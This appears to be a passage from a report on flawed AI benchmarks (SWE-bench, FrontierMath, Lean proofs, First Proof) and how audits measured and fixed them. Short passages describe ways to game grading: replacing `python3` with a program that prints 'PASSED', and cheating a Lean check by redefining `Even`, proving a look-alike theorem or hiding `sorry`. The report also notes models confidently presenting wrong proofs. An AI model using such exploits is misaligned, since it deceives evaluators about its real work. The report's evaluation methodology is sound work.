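If these verdicts are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. There could be more, because the engineers did not review 362 of the tasks.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so applying their 59.4% fault rate to the whole benchmark, which would give 297 faulty tasks, would probably overestimate the total. A test that rejects correct code makes a model fail, so faulty tasks are much more likely to end up in such a sample. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the sample helps explain why models fail, but that an estimate for the full benchmark would need a representative sample. The following example uses OpenAI's numbers for the audited tasks and invented ones for the rest.

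| | o3 solves inconsistently | o3 solves consistently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty task | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Sound task | 56 | 344 | 400 |
| Total | 138 | 362 | 500 |

Here 59.4% of the audited tasks are faulty, but only 20% of all tasks.

OpenAI's way of choosing the sample also leaves out some tasks with faulty tests. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so such tasks are less likely to be among the 138. A model may even pass a strict test because the reference fix was in its training data. The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model's consistent success is therefore weak evidence that a task's tests are fair.

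Aggarwal and Hu used two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each judge received a task's description and tests and assessed whether every correct fix by a competent developer who hadn't seen the tests would pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both judges predicted that some correct fix would fail. On tasks set aside to check the method, they flagged 89% of those with known strict tests and 4% of those known to be fine. The set-aside tasks were clear cases, such as those on which all three of OpenAI's developers had agreed, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones. Of the 500 tasks, they flagged 117, or 23%.

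Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the strict tests and reran them on 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. But loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% therefore overestimates how many failed patches were correct, although the gap between the two figures supports the judges' choice of which tasks to flag.

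### SWE-bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company that produces data and evaluations for AI developers, built SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. To make the tests fairer, Scale added to each issue a list of requirements and a description of the necessary interfaces. The best models' scores on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

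OpenAI retracted its recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, in which the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

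The audit began with an automated filter, which examined each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts to solve it. Two separate reviews then covered the tasks the filter flagged. In one, AI agents based on Codex investigated each task several times. They could inspect the repository and run the tests, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers assessed each task.

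| Stage | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the automated filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Judged broken after the agents' review | 200 | 27.4% |
| Judged broken in the engineers' review | 249 | 34.1% |

The engineers had to form their own view from the description, the tests and the reference fix before they could consult the AI's analysis. This order makes them less likely to look only where the AI had looked, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment tended to do. They are also more likely to notice what the AI missed, and they have their own view to compare with its claims.

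The safeguard is only partial, because the engineers could read the AI's analysis before they assigned their labels. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them changed their minds. The engineers also reviewed only flagged tasks, and if they knew this, they may have expected to find a fault in each one. OpenAI could have measured this effect by mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling them.

In the engineers' total, OpenAI counts only 249 of the 286 tasks as broken, even though it reports that "not broken" was not the most common label for any of them. A minimum severity or level of agreement could account for the other 37, but OpenAI doesn't state the rule.

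### What the 74% overlap measures

OpenAI used four categories of fault: overly strict tests, underspecified descriptions, tests that cover too little, and misleading descriptions. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories that the agents' review assigned in 74% of cases. The Decoder writes that the agents and the engineers agreed in 74% of cases, which sounds like agreement on whether a task was broken rather than on what kind of fault it had.

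Suppose the agents' review assigns "overly strict tests" to 100 tasks, and the engineers choose that category for 74 of them. The overlap is 74% regardless of how many other faults the engineers find. The engineers were also more likely than the agents to choose several categories for one task, which makes overlap more likely. They named low test coverage as the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with 30 (4.1%) in the agents' review. The agents may therefore have overlooked many tests that accept wrong code.

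The totals set a minimum for how many tasks both reviews judged broken. Both covered the same 286 tasks, so at least 200 + 249 − 286 = 163 must be on both lists. Even perfect agreement would not reveal the faults that the filter missed.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If 10% of those were faulty, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. Researchers can sometimes estimate how many faults nobody found, but they need checks that cover the same tasks and don't depend on one another, and OpenAI's two reviews both depended on the filter.

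### OpenAI's interest and the independent audits

OpenAI stood to gain from finding strict tests, because such tests lower its own models' scores. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to 8 July 2026, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with the benchmark DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But OpenAI also had to withdraw advice it had given less than five months earlier.

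Scale AI, by contrast, has an interest in finding few faults, since it built the benchmark. Its researchers still repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%, after reviewing them all (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of these tasks had problems with the grading software or its environment. Another 190 tasks, or 26% of the total, had requirements missing from the description, a description that contradicted the tests, or inadequate tests. These categories are closer to OpenAI's, and the 26% is closer to its 30%.

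In one of these tasks, the tests for a new cache checked only what happens when something goes wrong, so code that never stored or returned anything could pass. Dan and colleagues removed tasks like this one instead of writing new tests.

Their work also suggests how much an automated filter can miss. They repaired 119 tasks by adding a requirement that the tests enforced but the description omitted. Only 25 of these repairs came from a flag that an engineer had confirmed, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set. Many were small additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list, and some agents may have guessed them correctly without the repair.

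When the engineers rewrote a description in response to a flag, they checked the new text by having a second engineer write a solution from it. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, and the solution had to pass the hidden tests. A pass proves that someone can solve the task from the new description, but another correct solution might still fail the tests.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a similar rule for SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents. A task's tests count as "too strict" only after an AI agent has written an alternative fix and the tests have rejected it. Of 2,265 tasks, 1,091 received this verdict. Claude and GPT models both upheld it for 963 of them and disagreed about the other 128. Running the tests shows whether they reject the alternative fix, but a model still has to judge whether that fix is correct.

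Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 258 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, or 35%. One judge was an OpenAI model, but the other, Claude, did as well alone on the final validation tasks as the two did together. Aggarwal and Hu found no set of SWE-bench Pro tasks they could safely assume were sound, so they measured the rate of false flags only on SWE-bench Verified.

The company Datacurve compared SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, its own benchmark. It ran ten model configurations on 30 random tasks from each and had an AI judge decide which patches were correct. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests in SWE-bench Pro accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. DeepSWE's rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

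Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and a later check, reported in *Veritas* (2026), found weaknesses in DeepSWE too. On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the reference fix still received full marks after one block of its changes was removed. The two results could both be accurate, because Datacurve measured how often the tests misjudged patches that agents wrote, while the later check measured how many tasks had a gap in their tests. Agents would seldom benefit from such a gap if their patches rarely left out exactly that block.

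### Patches that pass and are still wrong

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on 877 patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something else.

Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that no existing test could detect. For each patch, a language model wrote new tests designed to pass with the patch and fail with the reference fix, or the reverse. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. But a patch can behave differently from the reference fix without being wrong, for example on an input nobody should use. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51.

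The share of wrong patches in this sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%. Even with the code, the reference fix and a test that showed the difference, the researchers couldn't label most of the patches, because the issues didn't make clear what the program should do. Counting only the patches they were sure about, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

Yu and colleagues used planted errors to improve the tests. They had a model write subtly wrong versions of the reference fix that still passed the original tests, then write new tests to catch them. They ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks fell by a similar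 amount on average, so the tests for these harder tasks were no better.

Yu and colleagues read through the new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required something specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving those 53 tasks out instead lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of the 11,041. Neither percentage directly measures how many patches are wrong, because some of the remaining tests may also be too strict, as the Django password example suggests.

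The software that runs the tests can also produce a false pass. Dan and colleagues found that the original SWE-bench Pro graded an agent's work in the same environment the agent had used. A script could get full marks without changing the project's code by replacing the `python3` program with one that printed "PASSED". Their new version copies the patch into a clean environment before running the tests.

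Generated tests can also reveal errors in human labels. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study of 257 Java patches that people had labeled correct. Newly generated tests flagged 16 of them as possibly wrong. Closer inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong and the other six were right, so relying on the tests alone would have fixed ten errors but introduced six.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests with the judgment of specialists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them, and decided whether they would merge each one. After adjusting for inconsistency in these decisions, METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed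 the tests.

Many of these rejections were for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, though others were for failing to resolve the issue or breaking other code. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The maintainers may also have overlooked some errors, since they couldn't run the tests and METR had told them that the patches had passed.

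METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches, from 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They would have merged a patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. This low rate may still be consistent with the audits that found strict tests in a large share of tasks. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as about 18%, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have real faults as well. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than correctness, so they could turn down a patch that resolved the issue.

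## FrontierMath: expert answer keys, their correction, and machine-checked proofs

Wang and colleagues could not label most of the SWE-bench patches they manually inspected, because the issues were unclear about what the program should do. A mathematics problem with a single numerical answer ought to avoid this difficulty. Its author works out the answer in advance, and a script compares a model's answer with the answer key. If the two differ, the researchers record an error.

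That label is correct only if the key gives the right answer to the problem as worded. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had contained errors, even though mathematicians had written the problems and other mathematicians had reviewed them. Epoch had previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed.

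### How mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems

More than 60 mathematicians helped create the benchmark, according to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024). A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, and its answer had to be hard to guess and checkable by a script, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Many answers are very large numbers, so a model that skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

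Expert reviewers checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this error rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet. They planned to extend the reviews and offer larger rewards to people who reported errors.

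A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. Epoch then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed 10% in its calculations to be cautious.

### Small faults that spoil a label

Epoch's estimate covered fatally ambiguous problem statements, faults in the answer key, and faults in the script that compares answers. A small oversight can cause such a fault, as a much easier, invented problem shows: how many pairs of integers (a, b) satisfy a² + b² = 25? The answer is 12, because eight pairs use 3 and 4, in either order and with either sign on each number, and four use 0 and 5.

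| Fault | What went wrong | Verdict on a model that answers 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated problem | The author meant positive integers and recorded 2 | Wrong |
| Wrong answer in the key | The author forgot the pairs with a zero and recorded 8 | Wrong |
| Ambiguous problem | The author asked in how many ways 25 is a sum of two squares, ignored order and sign, and recorded 2 | Wrong |
| Faulty script | The key contains 12, but the script can't read the format of the model's answer | Wrong |

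In every row the model has given a defensible answer, and the benchmark counts it as an error.

FrontierMath had real cases of this kind. Its Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026 while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. According to the changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grading script, so Epoch regraded the saved answers, and five model configurations gained credit. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch could not reuse the old answers and had to rerun every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only two of them solved the corrected problem.

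Epoch also corrected problem PLD1, which had been public for almost a year in a set dated February 2025. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was the right answer to the problem as misstated.

Two models are very unlikely to reach the same 12-digit number through unrelated mistakes. If they agree with each other but not with the key, they have either solved the problem as written or made the same mistake, and someone should check the key. Agreement on a yes-or-no question would be much weaker evidence.

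### The correction of 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. Version 2 followed on 12 June. The counts come from the changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

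| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The research-level problems in Tier 4 were no more likely to be faulty than those in Tiers 1–3, but they may have been harder to repair. Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1–3.

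Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Neither it nor the changelog breaks them down into wrong answers, misstated problems, ambiguities and faulty scripts. The two documents also don't name the AI models Epoch used or the people who reviewed the flags, or explain how those people decided. They don't give the number of flags rejected, so an outsider can't calculate the precision of the AI review.

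The AI review had flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117, by 11 May, and Epoch eventually corrected or removed 147. Even if every flag was valid, at least 30 or so faulty problems must have come to light later. The AI review may have been unfinished in May, or people may have found errors that the AI had missed. In the second case, a review by AI alone would have left many faults in place.

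### What happened to the scores

All models scored higher on version 2, and their ranking stayed much the same. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores suggest how large the effect was. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4 on version 1. A newsletter by Doroshenko lists its version 2 scores as 82% and 59%.

Faulty problems alone could account for nearly all of this difference. In version 1, 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound. If GPT-5.4 Pro could solve 82% of those and was marked wrong on every faulty problem, its score on version 1 would have been 0.82 × 0.57, or 47%.

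| | Score on version 2 | Share of sound problems in version 1 | Predicted score on version 1 | Actual score on version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 82% | 57% | 47% | 50% |
| Tier 4 | 59% | 62% | 36% | 38% |

The predictions are close for both sets. This is only a rough check, because the two evaluations may have used different settings and the calculation assumes that the repaired problems are about as hard as the rest. Still, it suggests that the model almost always lost a point when a problem in version 1 was faulty.

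It also explains why the ranking hardly moved. If a faulty problem counts against every model, all scores shrink by about the same factor. Two models that solve 80% and 90% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 would have scored about 46% and 52% on version 1, so the better model would still have led, but by 6 points instead of 10.

Absolute scores were far more misleading. In October 2025, Epoch estimated how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve. It pooled all its runs of every model and found that at least one run had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. Epoch then drew ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch concluded that repeated attempts would probably not raise the total past 70%, and that the models could not solve about 20% of the problems, even allowing for errors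 in 10%.

The 57% that models had solved equals the share of Tiers 1–3 that turned out to be sound. The two figures agree partly by luck, because models may have matched the key on some faulty problems and failed some sound ones. But many problems that looked too hard were probably faulty. A model can attempt such a problem 132 times, as GPT-5 did with those ten, without matching a wrong answer in the key. In SWE-bench, too, tasks that a model kept failing were a good place to look for faulty tests.

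Version 1 would have been a poor source for collecting AI answers that contain errors. On the assumptions above, of every 100 problems in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro would fail about 10 of the 57 sound ones and be marked wrong on all 43 faulty ones. About four in five of its recorded errors would come from faulty problems. Some of those answers might also be wrong, but being marked wrong would not be evidence of it.

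### Why a second expert found so much less

The second reviews of 2024 found errors in about 5% of problems, and the 2026 review found them in 42%. Chance in choosing the subsample is unlikely to explain the difference. Besiroglu and colleagues' announcement doesn't state how many problems the second reviewers read, but even a small sample should have revealed an error rate well above 5%. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the reviewers recognised every fault, they would find at most one faulty problem in a random sample of 20 only about 3 times in 10,000.

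More likely, the second reviewers missed most of the errors. If the error rate was the same for them as for the reviewers of 2026, they found about 5 in every 42 errors, or 12%. Using Epoch's later figure of 7% instead of 5% raises that detection rate to 17%. Both rates are approximate, because Epoch added more problems after the announcement and the two reviews may have judged differently what counted as an error. But Epoch described the errors found in 2026 as fatal, so a stricter standard probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

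Second reviewers also had a harder job than first reviewers, because any obvious mistakes had probably been fixed before a problem reached them. The remaining mistakes were ones a competent mathematician had already missed, and another mathematician with similar training and time is likely to miss many of them too. Majority votes have the same problem, but here the errors are subtle even for experts.

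A reviewer may need hours or days to confirm an answer from scratch, and few can do so outside their own field. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, looked at some of the research-level problems and said that none was really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

A reviewer who takes the shortcut of checking each step of the author's solution can miss an error in the problem statement. In the problem about 25, a solution that begins "let a and b be positive" leads correctly to 2. After reading it, the reviewer knows what the author meant and may not notice that the word "positive" is missing from the statement. Someone who has only the statement will count 12 pairs and discover the mismatch.

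An AI model can easily supply this second kind of check if it can solve the problem. In November 2024, no model that Epoch tested solved more than 2% of FrontierMath, so Epoch could learn almost nothing from a disagreement between a model and the answer key. By the spring of 2026, the best models could solve most of the sound problems, and a disagreement was a good reason to recheck the problem and its answer.

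Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions from many fields, has had the same problem with its answer key. Its original reviewers did not have to verify a question writer's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. A later review for the exam's organisers estimated that about 18% of answers in biology, chemistry and health were disputed. The estimates differ partly because scientists can disagree about what the literature shows. FrontierMath's reviewers could in principle settle every case by calculation, once they had agreed on how to interpret the problem.

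### When the models under test help to correct the key

Epoch used AI to find the faults in FrontierMath, the benchmark it uses to measure AI models. This creates a risk of circularity, because a label may be used to test a model that helped make it or that shares the mistakes of whoever made it.

Suppose the key to the problem about 25 contains the wrong answer 8, and most models also forget the pairs with a zero. Their answers agree with the key, so nobody flags the problem, and the models get credit for a mistake. Now suppose the key contains the correct answer 12 and the models answer 8. A reviewer convinced by their argument might change the key to 8. Both mistakes favour the models. One would therefore expect higher scores on version 2 from good corrections, but also from bad ones that moved the key towards the models' errors.

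Epoch's human review protects against this if the reviewers derived the answer themselves instead of only reading the AI's argument against the key. Mathematical objections are also easier to verify than most, because a reviewer can often write a short program that counts the cases directly, or test a disputed formula on small numbers.

The scores also limit how many answers in the new key can still be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the key on 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4. Unless it made the same mistakes as the key, at most 13% of the key's answers for Tiers 1–3 and 12% for Tier 4 are wrong.

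Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems in version 2 of FrontierMath, because models might otherwise learn the answers in training. Keeping the rest private makes the benchmark a better test, but it also means that few outside mathematicians can check those problems and report errors.

### What Lean checks

Some researchers avoid answer keys by asking models for something that a computer can verify without knowing the answer, such as a graph or a formula with certain properties. The hard part is then writing the program that checks those properties. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch removed two problems from another of its benchmarks in July 2026 because their verification programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Most open questions in mathematics also cannot be tested this way, because they call for a proof of a general statement.

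Adamczewski and Bloom therefore require a formal proof in Lean. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  exact ha.add hb
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if a and b are even natural numbers, then their sum is even. The proof comes after it, and here it refers to a fact that already has a complete proof in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

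Lean translates the proof into a chain of elementary steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the kernel but not the person or AI model that wrote the proof. If a model produces a million lines that nobody has read, the kernel will still reject them if a single step is invalid.

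Every proof rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Adamczewski and Bloom permit only Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, the first treats two logically equivalent statements as equal. The second does the same for objects that a mathematician has chosen to regard as equivalent, such as two moments exactly 24 hours apart when only the time of day matters. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. Most working mathematicians accept all three.

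Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

Mathematicians use the placeholder `sorry` in Lean to sketch an argument and fill in the gaps later. Lean accepts it with a warning, because `sorry` adds an axiom from which anything follows. In a long proof, one `sorry` inside a minor lemma leaves the whole result unproven, and a reader could easily overlook it. Listing the axioms the final theorem depends on reveals it.

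A model might also cheat in less obvious ways, such as proving a different theorem with a similar name or redefining `Even` so that every number is even. Adamczewski and Bloom check submissions with Comparator, a program by the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the model's theorem is identical to a trusted copy of the statement, including every definition they depend on. It rejects any axiom beyond the three. It then compiles the model's proof in isolation and runs all of it through the kernel again, so nothing the model changed on its own machine can affect the verdict.

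The kernel and Comparator could have bugs. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch writes that Lean surely has some, but expects false proofs to get through extremely rarely and to be fairly easy to recognise. A machine-checked proof is far stronger evidence than an expert's signature, but only for the formal statement, which somebody had to write and could have got wrong.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

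Mathematicians have long looked for a brick whose three sides, three face diagonals and central diagonal all have whole-number lengths. Someone might put the conjecture that such a brick exists into Lean like this:

```lean
theorem perfect_brick : ∃ a b c x y z w : ℕ,
    a^2 + b^2 = x^2 ∧ a^2 + c^2 = y^2 ∧
    b^2 + c^2 = z^2 ∧ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = w^2 := by
  exact ⟨0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, by norm_num⟩
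```

The sign ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". The sides are a, b and c, and the four equations correctly state Pythagoras's theorem for the diagonals. But natural numbers in Lean include 0, and the statement doesn't require the sides to be positive. The last line therefore proves the statement with a brick of size zero, which leaves the intended problem unsolved. The proof is valid and contains no `sorry`, and Comparator would accept it.

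The author has to require that each side is greater than zero. An obvious fix, requiring only that the sides are not all zero, would still allow a = 0, b = 3 and c = 4, a flat rectangle that satisfies every equation with diagonals of 3, 4, 5 and 5.

A missing condition can also make a statement false. The claim that every even number is the sum of two primes fails for 2, so it can be disproved in one line if the author forgets to exclude small numbers. Other faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied exactly from a paper can mean something different in Lean.

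This kind of fault resembles the badly chosen property in the "/safedir" example and the misstated problems in FrontierMath. But a reviewer of a Lean proof needs to read only the statement and its definitions, often a few lines, while a reviewer of a FrontierMath answer has to check both the question and a long solution.

### How Epoch vetted the 68 statements

*FrontierMath Erdős* draws on the many hundreds of problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

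Fifty of the statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Its contributors had already translated them into Lean, and anyone can inspect and correct their work. Where the collection offered several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one he thought represented it best. Epoch had AI write the other 18 statements, and Bloom then checked that each one matched the original problem.

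Bloom is as well placed as anyone to judge what a problem means, but spotting a fault in a Lean statement takes different knowledge, such as that natural numbers in Lean include 0 and how Lean treats subtraction. When Epoch announced the benchmark, it described the 18 statements as fairly simple but acknowledged that they might contain errors and that it had no Lean experts of its own. It was looking for more experts to review them.

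Sometimes the original problem is too vague for any formal translation to be simply correct. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and obtained valid proofs or disproofs for nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved.

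Problem 741 is one of the doubtful cases. It concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set as N grows. For some sets, this share keeps rising and falling. Mathematicians can then use the upper density, the level that the highs approach, or the lower density, the level that the lows approach. Erdős's wording does not make clear which density he meant. The AI system disproved the conjecture for sets whose share settles and proved it for upper density, but the version with lower density is still open. All the proofs were valid, but whether they answered Erdős's question depends on how his wording is interpreted. Bloom had the same difficulty with at least three problems in the new benchmark. For each, he chose the version that seemed closest to the spirit of the original, which was usually the hardest.

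The results provide some evidence about the statements. Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on all 68 conjectures, with one attempt and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, at least two for each, without resolving any.

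A model that tries for hours to prove or disprove a statement would very probably find a solution as simple as zero, so those 56 statements are unlikely to contain a fault as crude as the one in the brick example. The model's failures are no evidence against a subtler fault, because a statement slightly easier than the problem Erdős had in mind can still be too hard for the model.

A specialist who studies a solution has another chance to notice such a fault, because a proof that depends on one usually has to use it somewhere. Bloom wrote informal explanations of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions. For problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, he worked through the disproof and recast it in terms of lattices, which he considers a more natural setting. An argument that relied on an accidental loophole would be very unlikely to survive that process. Bloom describes his explanations as placeholders until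 mathematicians have studied the proofs properly, and he considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five.

Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. It mentions no faulty statement among them, which is mildly reassuring, though listing solutions isn't the same as auditing the statements.

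### What a missing Lean proof leaves open

Lean is better at confirming correct proofs than at exposing wrong ones. Of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts in the benchmark run, 66 either used up the metered budget without a verified proof or were settled only after exceeding it. A model that runs out of budget may have no argument, a wrong one, or a correct one that it couldn't translate into Lean.

The translation can be an enormous task. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026, its ordinary-language argument took 18 pages. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Mathlib and had to be proved from scratch.

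A failed translation is therefore not enough to show that a written proof is faulty. The most conclusive evidence is a formal disproof of one of its steps. If the proof relies on a lemma about all whole numbers, and the kernel accepts a counterexample to that lemma, then the proof contains an error, as long as the formal lemma matches the one its author meant. This method can't catch an error when the step is true but the reason given for it is wrong, because Lean can't refute a true statement. Somebody then has to judge whether the written argument has a real gap or only leaves out details that a specialist could supply.

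This limit matters for the largest collection of AI-written proofs so far. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, The Next Web reported. The release solved many of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* at once, and Epoch links to the release's Lean proofs and papers.

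For those conjectures, outsiders have a trusted statement that OpenAI didn't write, and they can use Comparator to check whether a Lean proof establishes exactly that statement. For a manuscript on another topic, OpenAI may have supplied both the formal statement and the proof. Lean's kernel can still check the proof, but a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, specialists have to referee the whole argument.

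## First Proof: specialist referees for AI-written proofs

In 2026, the First Proof project has tested AI systems on three sets of unpublished research problems. The systems answer with proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which neither an answer key nor Lean can check, so specialists have to read them. In the first round nobody was assigned to do this, and OpenAI had to publicly change its assessment of one of its own proofs.

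### February 2026: ten problems and no referees

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but had never made them public, so no model could have learned them in training. Anyone could work on the questions for a week before the solutions appeared.

A model's confidence did not indicate whether its proof was correct. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the First Proof team found that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs held up under expert review.

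OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the problems and published ten attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six of them, including the one for problem 2, had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, OpenAI had reduced that number to five. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the official First Proof commentary and further analysis by the community had convinced the company that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. OpenAI doesn't say which step fails.

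Pachocki had based his list on feedback from experts, so people with relevant knowledge had presumably looked at the proof and not found the error. For some problems, OpenAI presented the attempt that people judged best out of several. This may have made errors harder to find, because choosing the attempt that looks best removes only the flaws that people notice. OpenAI also asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them, which made it hard to tell how much of the work was the model's own.

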